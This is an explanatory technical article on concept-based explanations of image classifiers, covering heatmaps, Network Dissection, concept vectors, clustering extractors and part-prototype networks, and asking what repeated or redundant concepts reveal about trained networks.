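# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and what redundant concepts reveal about trained networks

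## Image classifiers and what counts as a concept

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as 200 species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numbers are learned from labelled pictures rather than set by a programmer. They can be very accurate, but the arithmetic doesn't show a person why the network chose a class. A concept-based explanation tries to show this by describing the decision in terms of parts, textures, colours or typical patches ("hooked beak", "green feathers"), usually with a number for how much each contributed. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, sorts the methods into nine categories and finds that most of their applications are in medicine.

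### From a photograph to a class score

ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional neural network, takes in a photograph of an albatross as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter belongs to one *unit* (also called a channel or, loosely, a neuron), which multiplies the values beneath the filter by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The results, one per position, form the unit's *feature map*, a coarse map of where the unit's pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to these feature maps. Units near the input respond to edges and contours, and those near the output respond to larger components such as object parts, as Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023) describe in *Explainable Image Classification*.

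An astronomy paper that reuses the network, *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), gives the layer sizes. The last convolutional layer represents the albatross image as 2,048 feature maps, each a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The layer's *width*, or number of units, is therefore 2,048. At each of the 49 positions, the units produce 2,048 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *activation space*. Patches with similar activations lie close together in that space, whether or not they look alike to a person.

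Two steps remain. Pooling averages each feature map over the grid, which leaves one number per unit. Then each class gets a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is the pooled activation of unit $k$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that links this unit to class $c$. The sum $S_c$ is the *class score*, or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. For 200 bird species, these weighted sums alone use 409,600 weights.

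Training sets a network's weights using gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that should reduce errors on the training pictures. The *training error* is the share of those pictures that the network still gets wrong. A low training error is weak evidence that the network will classify new pictures well. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks often have more weights than training examples, so infinitely many models fit the examples perfectly without coming near the best possible predictor. Researchers call a network overparameterised when it has more capacity than its task needs, though they have several tests for this, which may disagree.

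Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. This design instead processes the photograph as a sequence of patches, and its neurons no longer correspond directly to places in the photograph, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*.

### Where the network looks

The older way to explain the albatross decision is a heatmap, or saliency map: a coloured overlay that marks the regions that mattered for a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived one kind, the class activation map, simply by changing the order of two sums. Apart from a constant factor, $F_k$ is the sum of the unit's activations $f_k(p)$ over all grid positions $p$. The class score is therefore a sum of products $w_k^c f_k(p)$, one for every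 unit at every position, and the order of addition makes no difference. Adding over the units first gives each position a value of its own:

$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$$

Added over all positions, these values give the class score $S_c$. Stretched to the size of the photograph, they form the heatmap.

Zhou and colleagues used such maps to locate birds. Their network had 1,024 units on a 14-by-14 grid and had never been trained on bounding boxes. They drew boxes around the bright areas of its maps, and in 41.0% of the bird pictures the overlap with the true box reached the usual threshold of one half, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the pictures to these boxes raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%.

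A heatmap adds up the contributions of 1,024 units at each position, so it doesn't show which units made a spot bright. A bright spot at the albatross's head could come from a unit for hooked beaks, a unit for white plumage or a unit for the sea behind the bird, and the map would be the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints nearly identical maps of one dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Maps for different classes sometimes do differ, as when Zhou and colleagues obtained a map for "dome" on the round upper part of a domed building and one for "palace" on the flat lower part. Even then, a map shows a location but not which property there affected the prediction. Sometimes the location is also misleading, as in a picture from *Lost in Context* (2024) where the heatmap falls on a sofa while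 the lakeside setting influences the prediction.

Heatmaps have had mixed results in experiments with people. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heatmaps on 1,150 participants and found that the heatmaps' usefulness varied widely across three realistic scenarios. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that heatmaps helped people no more than the nearest training images did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who worked with the classifier and its heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

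### Four things called a concept

Concept-based methods try to show what a classifier detects in an image, but researchers define "concept" differently. Poeta and colleagues allow any abstraction, including a colour or an idea, and formally define a concept as the set of all attributes that a set of objects share. For Lee and colleagues, a concept is by default a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". Kamakshi and Krishnan define it as a vector that maps to interpretable regions of the image, so in their definition a concept is inside the network.

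*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a concept from its representation, which is whatever stands for the concept inside the network. A concept is a function from pictures to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The distinction matters when counting concepts, because two units with quite different weights can represent the same one.

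In actual explanations, "concept" refers to four kinds of object. One is a *labelled unit*. Network Dissection, as Poeta and colleagues describe it, compares a unit's feature map with regions that people have marked for 1,197 visual concepts in 63,305 pictures. The unit receives the label whose regions best overlap its map, and many units can receive the same label. A later method, Net2Vec, identified concepts better from combinations of units than from single units, and its results also showed that one unit could serve several concepts. Freiesleben considers the evidence that single units represent human concepts very weak.

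A *direction in activation space*, or concept vector, represents a concept across many units. To find the direction for "beak", a researcher collects pictures with and without beaks and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. A single unit is the special case of a direction along one axis.

Without labels, an algorithm can find *clusters of image regions* with similar activations, such as patches of green plumage. A person has to look at each cluster and name it, and some clusters may have no sensible name.

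A *prototype* is a learned vector, usually matched to a patch of a training picture, such as the hooked beak of one parrot. A part-prototype network classifies a new picture of a bird by comparing the picture's patches with these vectors. Prototypes are part of the model's weights, unlike clusters that someone finds after training.

### The snow behind the snowmobile

A snowy background is a harder case than a beak because it helps to identify a snowmobile but isn't part of one. In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues changed the weights of one layer of VGG16, an older convolutional network, so that the layer produced the same output for snow as for asphalt road. They needed only one doctored picture for the edit, showing a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. The edit changed the network's label for a motor scooter in the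 snow from "snowmobile" to "motor scooter".

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it only tends to occur alongside the object, as fingers do with a band aid. Snow is spurious for a snowmobile, because a snowmobile in a showroom is still a snowmobile. The sea behind the albatross is also spurious, and the paper's instructions for crowdworkers list water behind that bird as an example of background. The distinction is not always so clear, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that their edit would be wrong for any class that cannot be recognised without snow.

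Snow is better described as a concept of the dataset. It is linked with snowmobiles in the photographs that people happened to take, and another collection can break that link. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) does this for 33 classes, from African elephant to warplane, by placing every class on the same range of backgrounds, including snow. Datasets also limit what an explanation can mention. As *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) describes, methods that use predefined concepts build their explanations from the labels in a "probe" dataset, a set of pictures labelled with concepts. If nobody labelled snow in those pictures, the explanation will not mention snow, however much the classifier depends on it.

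Freiesleben's test says that part of a network represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The scooter is good evidence that the second condition is met, since changing how the network handled snow changed the label. But the edit acted on a pattern across a whole layer, so it isn't evidence that a single unit represents snow. Most decisions also didn't depend on snow. Of 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow, the edit turned only three from right to wrong, presumably because the others had enough other evidence for their class. An explanation that lists snow can therefore be right about the classifier but useless as a description of a snowmobile, because snow is a feature of the dataset and this network, not of the vehicle.

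How snow would appear depends on the kind of concept used. A direction for snow exists only if someone thinks of snow and collects examples of it. Clustering can find snow without anyone specifying it, but may group it with clouds and white fur. A prototype would be an actual image patch of white ground, and it wouldn't show whether the match came from the patch's colour or its smoothness.

### Built in or extracted afterwards

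Concepts can be built into a classifier's computation or extracted after training. The literature calls the first approach ante-hoc or explainable by design, and the second post-hoc. Concept bottleneck models and part-prototype networks are both ante-hoc. A concept bottleneck model predicts a value for each named concept, such as beak shape or wing colour, and computes the class scores from these values alone. Post-hoc methods suit anyone who cannot retrain the network, and they do not reduce its accuracy. Their main drawback, according to Poeta and colleagues, is that the network may not use the concepts they find.

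Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the network perfectly would be the network itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. A model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history could have an accurate "explanation" that refers to race, because race correlates with both in the data. Such an explanation lacks *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reproduces what the network computes. Kůr and colleagues find a similar problem in many extraction methods, which rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts they have found. The importance scores then describe the rebuilt network, whose output may differ from the original's.

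Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. The argument is strong for a model's computation but weaker for the concept names attached to it. Poeta and colleagues report that in bottleneck models, the value for a concept often carries extra information, for instance about the class itself, so the number labeled "beak shape" may encode more than the shape of the beak. Many models with built-in concepts also lose some accuracy, although several match ordinary networks.

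### The pictures behind the experiments

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections:

- CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with more than 100 visual attributes, and more of the methods that Poeta and colleagues reviewed use it than any other dataset.
- Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 pictures of animals and 85 numeric attributes.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, from albatross to snowmobile.
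- Places365 has some 10 million pictures of scenes, such as kitchens and coastlines.
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 60,000 tiny pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes.

### When a concept appears more than once

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes an odd result from an earlier method that picked out the most important units for the ImageNet class "groom" and sorted them into core and spurious. The pictures for the first four units show semantically the same thing, and their heatmaps are similar, yet the method classified three of the units as spurious and one as core.

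This is a *repeated concept*, meaning that the explanation lists it more than once, judging by label, picture or image region. A concept is a *redundant concept* only if removing it changes little because others carry the same information. The four groom units may be redundant, but they may also respond to differences that the pictures don't make clear, or the method may have split one thing into several. Some readers still take repetition as a sign that the network is overparameterised. What can we conclude about a trained network when an explanation lists the same concept several times?

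## Prototypes learned inside the classifier

The groom units appeared in an explanation that researchers made after training. In a part-prototype network, the prototypes are part of the classifier itself, but the same body part can still appear in several of them. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such network, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). Its co-author Rudin has argued against explaining opaque models after the fact. ProtoPNet recognises a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head to the head of one known clay-coloured sparrow and its wing to the wing of another.

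### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a network such as ResNet-34, pre-trained on ImageNet, and adds two small layers that set the number of units to 128, 256 or 512. The output for a bird photograph is again a 7-by-7 grid. The vector of activations at one position, written $z$, represents one patch.

The prototype layer comes next. It contains ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, or 2,000 in total, and each prototype $p$ is a vector of the same length as $z$. The layer computes the squared distance $d^2 = \lVert z - p \rVert^2$ between every prototype and every patch, and converts it to a similarity:

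$$s(z, p) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when a patch matches exactly. As the distance grows, the similarity falls towards zero. For each prototype the layer keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so the result shows how strongly the prototype's pattern occurs somewhere in the picture. The class score is a weighted sum of these maxima:

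$$S_c = \sum_j w_j^c \, \max_z s(z, p_j)$$

For example, suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and a photograph of an albatross has three patches. The albatross class has a head prototype at (0.8, 0.2).

| Patch | Squared distance to head prototype | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Head (0.7, 0.4) | 0.05 | 2.86 |
| Branch (0.5, 0.6) | 0.25 | 1.57 |
| Wing (0.1, 0.9) | 0.98 | 0.69 |

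The maximum is 2.86, from the head patch. A wing prototype at (0.2, 0.9) matches the wing patch with a similarity of 3.92. A gull's head prototype at (0.5, 0.1) also matches the albatross's head patch best, but with a similarity of only 2.09. If the albatross prototypes each have weight 1 and the gull prototype has weight −0.5, the class score for "albatross" is 2.86 + 3.92 − 0.5 × 2.09 = 5.74.

An exact copy of the head prototype would match the same patch and add another 2.86 to the score, although the picture still contains one head. If the two prototypes each get a weight of 0.5 instead, the score returns to 5.74 and the network computes exactly what it did before, but its explanation lists the head twice.

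In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype of its species with a similarity score of 6.499, and the bird's wing matched a wing prototype with a score of 4.392. To show where a match occurs, ProtoPNet enlarges the prototype's 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. It displays this rectangle next to the prototype's own patch from a training picture.

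### How training places the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while the final weights stay at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. It minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The cluster and separation terms are averages over the $n$ training pictures, where $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the correct class of picture $i$:

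$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_z \lVert z - p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_z \lVert z - p\rVert^2$$

The cluster term pulls at least one patch of every picture towards a prototype of the picture's species, and the separation term pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training pictures of its species. Each prototype is then the network's representation of an actual patch, so ProtoPNet can display it as a photograph. Projection could alter predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. For $m$ prototypes per class, the required lead is $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For ten prototypes,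 that is always more than 13.8 points, which exceeds the woodpecker's head and wing similarities combined, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

The last stage of training adjusts only the final layer's weights. A penalty pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is an albatross because it doesn't look like a gull". On cropped bird photographs, six versions of ProtoPNet reached accuracies between 76.1% and 80.2%. Compared with the same networks without prototypes, the largest drop was 3.5 percentage points, while the two versions built on older VGG networks gained 1.5 and 2.9 points.

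None of the three terms rewards the ten prototypes of a species for differing from one another. The cluster term depends only on the nearest prototype, the separation term concerns other species, and cross-entropy depends only on the class scores. If the head is the best clue to a species, ten head prototypes may score well on all three terms. In Chen and colleagues' illustrations, the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a cardinal are all heads, and the three nearest to a Florida jay are all wings. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of unconstrained prototypes to gather on the most discriminative region. The training objective and the fixed count of ten are therefore a plausible cause of repetition in ProtoPNet, and neither depends on the size of the convolutional network.

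### Trees, shared pools and scoring sheets

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) replaces the long weighted sum with a binary decision tree, ProtoTree. Each node holds one prototype. The network measures how strongly that prototype occurs anywhere in the picture and sends the picture down both branches with weights that depend on the result. All species below a node share its prototype, so the tree doesn't need a separate copy for each one. The tree uses about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and is more accurate on birds and cars.

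*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) also lets species share prototypes but keeps the weighted sum. Its network, ProtoPool, has a pool of about 200 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has several slots, and each slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool, which training gradually narrows to one prototype. A loss term discourages a species from filling two slots with the same prototype, but it acts only on the assignments, so two nearly identical prototypes could still fill both slots. ProtoPool also takes the maximum similarity over the picture and subtracts the average, which favours prototypes that match one spot over those that match everywhere.

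Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed *PIP-Net* because one prototype often refers to several real-world concepts. Each unit of the network's last convolutional layer acts as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. A softmax makes the units compete at every position, so that a patch belongs mainly to one of them. In a first, self-supervised phase, the network learns without class labels to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. The final weights cannot be negative and most become zero, so the classifier works like a short scoring sheet on which each prototype that is present adds points to a few classes.

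Other designs address repetition within a class directly. TesNet adds a penalty that pushes the vectors of each class towards right angles with each other. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* argues that cross-entropy overpowers soft penalties like this one, and instead uses Stiefel geometry, which describes sets of vectors that are perpendicular by definition. Perpendicular vectors can still respond to the same place in a picture, for instance one to the colour of a head and another to its shape, so this constraint prevents copies of a vector but may still allow two prototypes for one body part.

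*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier prototypes, that they "usually focus on repetitive and redundant concepts". Its non-parametric method derives prototypes from the features of a large pre-trained model instead of learning them as free weights.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

Chen and colleagues distinguish ProtoPNet from after-the-fact methods because its explanations are "actually used during classification". *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider the network inherently interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture, and anyone with the similarities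 and weights can recompute a class score by hand. The third is an empirical claim, because similarity is measured as distance in activation space, and the convolutional layers that produce this space are as opaque as those of any other network.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people, and the reverse. In their first experiment, they took pictures of correctly classified birds whose heads matched a head prototype. They computed faint noise, at most 8 steps on a colour scale of 255, to move the match to the stomach. The species prediction stayed correct and the picture looked unchanged, but ProtoPNet now scored the bird's stomach as highly similar to the head prototype. On 200 test pictures, such noise displaced at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases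 with a ResNet-18 network and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately disturbed pictures cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

Somebody has to craft that noise, so the experiment mainly shows that the match is fragile. In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used an ordinary fault. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training pictures of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 untouched. Three networks classified 80% to 82% of test pictures correctly when the pictures of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when no pictures were. The networks had clearly learned to use the compression traces. Their explanations still showed plausible pairs of bird parts, and a reader could not have guessed from them that compression mattered.

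Randomly compressing all training pictures largely repaired this, with 76% to 78% accuracy on clean pictures. But someone has to suspect compression before trying that remedy. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a more general method, which measures how much each of several visual characteristics, such as texture, contributes to a match. The method can also reveal when two similar-looking prototypes depend on the same characteristics, but it can't test characteristics outside that set.

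A separate problem is that the rectangle on the photograph marks the grid position of the best match, but not all the pixels that influenced it. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map as if each position depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, but in a deep convolutional network a position can receive information from a much larger area, sometimes the whole picture.

### What people see in the matches

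Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge six part-prototype designs. They used images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They marked each match by outlining the strongest area of its heatmap rather than drawing a rectangle, because they had noticed that a rectangle could include parts of an animal when the match lay in the background.

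When workers saw a prototype alone and judged whether it marked a relevant, identifying part, they accepted 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes, 89.6% of ProtoTree's and 65.5% of ProtoPNet's. The rates were much lower when workers compared a prototype with the region it had matched in a new picture. They found the two conceptually similar in 43.0% of cases for TesNet, the highest of the six designs, 40.4% for ProtoPNet and 31.7% for ProtoPool, the lowest.

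In a third task, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a picture and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool. The ProtoPNet figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each prototype came with its class number and a confidence value, so a worker could count the class numbers without judging any resemblance. The task also left out pictures for which the ten prototypes alone would have given a different prediction. This excluded the great majority of pictures for ProtoPool, since ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of its decisions on birds, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%.

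Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to training for classification, which only requires the right prototype to be nearer than the wrong ones, even if it is still far away. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with one prototype per group, though those prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

A prototype that looks sensible in one picture can also stand for several things across many pictures. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, compare designs by purity, the share of a prototype's strongest patches that show its most frequent bird part. With the same ResNet-50 network, purity is 0.63 for PIP-Net, 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool and 0.13 for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's prototypes did very well with the workers, who saw one patch from each, but very badly on purity, which is measured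 over many patches. Counting repeated concepts from one picture per prototype is also unreliable, because two prototypes may both show a head in those pictures while their other matches differ.

### Three designs under the same conditions

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on the same ResNet-50 network and applied 22 measures of interpretability. They used CUB-200-2011, Stanford Cars, Animals with Attributes 2 and NICO, a set of animal pictures that they split so that training and test pictures had different backgrounds. The bird results, averaged over four runs, include the number of prototypes active in a typical picture. A prototype counts as active if its similarity exceeds a tenth of the highest similarity for that picture.

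| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 |

A person can't check 1,348 comparisons, but the score for a single class depends on far fewer. About 99.3% of ProtoPNet's final weights were practically zero, so an average class score used around 14 prototypes. Understanding why one species scored higher than the 199 others would still require checking far more than 14.

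Schlinge and colleagues also measured how much the five strongest prototypes in a picture differed from each other. In ProtoPNet, the prototypes' best matches lay close together and their vectors were similar, whereas in PIP-Net the locations were almost perfectly separate. Schlinge and colleagues attribute ProtoPNet's result to convolutional layers that encode general shape and colour more than distinct parts. If that is right, prototypes can lie close together because the whole activation space is poorly differentiated, not only because training produced several copies of one part. All three networks often connected one prototype with several body parts, and PIP-Net did only slightly better than the others.

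The comparison is fair between designs but understates how well each can perform. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10 points below their published accuracies on birds and cars, probably because Schlinge and colleagues halved the length of the prototype vectors. PIP-Net used a 7 by 7 grid of positions instead of its original 28 by 28, which makes precise localisation harder.

### Several examples, user corrections and isolated parts

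One response to ambiguous prototypes is to show more than one example of each. *This Looks Like Those*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, introduces ProtoConcepts, a method in which a prototype is a ball in activation space instead of a point. Every patch inside the ball has the same similarity to the prototype, so any training patch there illustrates it equally well. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single example suggested that the red throat was decisive. The several examples from ProtoConcepts suggested a broader concept that covers the grey head and its transition to the body, with red or grey at the throat.

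Classification accuracy stayed about the same, and people were somewhat better at telling which of the network's two leading classes it had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where chance is 50%. Davoodi and colleagues had found 96.0% for ProtoPNet, and the much lower result here supports the suspicion that their workers relied on the class numbers. ProtoConcepts does not discourage repeated prototypes. Its new cluster term pulls the nearest $k$ prototypes of a class towards each training picture, with $k$ set to ten for the ProtoPNet version, and all ten may settle on the same patch.

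YoursProtoP, a method by Michalski and colleagues, lets users correct a prototype that mixes two concepts, such as heads and wings. The user sorts the prototype's patches into two groups. The method then copies the corresponding unit of a PIP-Net and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other. For a study with 54 participants, an algorithm picked the ten most suspicious prototypes from each dataset. Participants judged 91.7% of the selected prototypes for birds, 86.1% of those for cars and 70.6% of those for pets inconsistent. Because of how the prototypes were selected, these figures don't measure how common the problem is. After the split, participants rated between 80% and 88% as more consistent. When the algorithm split the bird prototypes without users, the purity of the ten prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy remained at 84.3%. On a synthetic bird dataset,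 accuracy declined as the number of splits grew.

Neither method changes which pixels influence a match. This matters even more in vision transformers, whose attention mechanism mixes information from all patches. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested how much such networks depend on this mixing by processing each highlighted region without the rest of the picture. The accuracy of a transformer-based ProtoPNet on birds fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and retraining under the same restriction raised it only to 54.3%. When they instead painted over the region that supposedly supplied the evidence, the network still registered 83.7% of that evidence.

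The researchers' own design, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately from the start. Its class score is an exact sum of terms for individual parts and pairs of parts, and each term depends only on the pixels identified in the explanation. When they removed a part from a picture, the effect closely followed the part's stated contribution, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet. Accuracy on birds was 91.9%, 0.7 percentage points below the same model with unrestricted attention. Each class has one prototype for each of six parts, so it cannot have ten head prototypes, although the head can also contribute through up to five pairs.

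Isolation shows where the evidence comes from, but not which property of the part, such as its colour, its shape or a trace of compression, affected the decision. In a pilot study with 33 people, participants predicted IsoPartFormer's decision 51.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% for an earlier prototype-based transformer.

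## Concepts extracted from a trained classifier

Part-prototype networks need special layers and training that most classifiers don't have. A *concept extractor* is a method applied after a classifier is trained. It records one layer's activations on a set of pictures and searches those activations for structure. The kind of structure it searches for affects which concepts an explanation lists and how many times it lists each one.

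### Words for single units

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched single units with words. They merged five image datasets with human labels for objects, parts, materials and textures into one dataset called Broden, and added a colour name for every pixel.

To test whether a unit detects beaks, Network Dissection first finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges each feature map to the size of its picture, marks the area above this level and compares it with the area that people labelled "beak". The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with pixels counted over the whole dataset:

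$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both areas}}{\text{pixels in at least one area}}$$

If the unit marks 100 pixels, people marked 60 and the two areas share 20, the score is 20/140, or 0.14. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. If several labels pass, the unit is assigned only the one with the highest score.

The threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size meet it when they share about 8% of their pixels. The labels were still fairly good in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For the units there that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

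The user chooses the label set and the thresholds. Broden's merged labels omit positions such as "left" and "top", so a unit that detects left legs and a unit that detects right legs could both be labeled "leg".

To test whether concepts align with single units in particular, Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's 256 last-layer units, so that each new axis mixed all the old units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%, so single units match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. But if the next layer undid the rotation, the network's predictions would stay exactly the same. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different numbers of labelled concepts.

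### Directions learned from examples

Kim and colleagues introduced concept vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). For the concept "striped", a linear classifier separates a layer's activations for striped things from those for random pictures by a flat boundary:

$$w \cdot a + b = 0$$

Here $a$ is a vector of activations, and the classifier learns $w$ and $b$. The concept vector is $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side. Suppose a layer has two units, and activations are near (3, 3) for striped pictures and near (1, 1) for random ones. The concept vector then points in the direction (1, 1), so both units contribute equally. Network Dissection might label both units "striped" and list the concept twice, whereas this method lists it once.

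The user supplies each concept, its examples and the layer, so the method tests only concepts the user thought of. A user who tests "striped" and "zebra pattern" separately gets two vectors, even if they are almost parallel. Kim and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work.

### Clusters of image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that extracts concepts from a trained classifier. ACE takes 50 pictures of one class and cuts each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey and records the activations in a late layer. It then uses these activations to sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number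 of clusters around their averages. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and discards clusters that are small or come from only a few pictures.

People found the resulting clusters coherent. In a test, 30 participants identified the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

The choice of 25 is a matter of judgement. Another clustering algorithm that Ghorbani and colleagues tried typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they had to merge. Even the preferred version returned apparent duplicates. For one class, it listed wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts of similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should form one "ocean" concept.

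The grey filling also creates pictures unlike any in the training data, and the network may react to the filling or the segment's outline.

### One equation for several extractors

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that ACE and several later extractors solve versions of the same problem:

$$A \approx UV$$

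Each row of $A$ contains the activations for one patch or segment. Each row of $V$ is a concept vector, and the matching column of $U$ gives the amount of that concept in each patch or segment. The extractor fits $U$ and $V$ to make their product as close as possible to $A$. The user chooses the number of concepts.

Take a layer with three units and four patches of bird photographs: a close-up of a beak, some light plumage, a beak with plumage around it, and dense plumage. The third row of activations is the sum of the first two and the fourth is twice the second, so two concept vectors are enough:

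$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\\2&2&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two concepts are "beak", with vector (2, 1, 0), and "plumage", with vector (0, 1, 2). This is a *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) because neither $U$ nor $V$ may contain negative numbers. For these four patches, it is the only exact NMF with two concepts, apart from the order and scale of the concepts.

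Other constraints give different concepts. K-means, for example, allows each patch only one concept. With two clusters, it puts the beak patches in one and the plumage patches in the other, with centres at (2, 1.5, 1) and (0, 1.5, 3). The patch with both a beak and plumage counts only as "beak", and the product no longer equals $A$. With three clusters, one of the equally good solutions separates light plumage from dense plumage, although their activations point in the same direction. K-means can therefore repeat a concept only because it occurs at two strengths.

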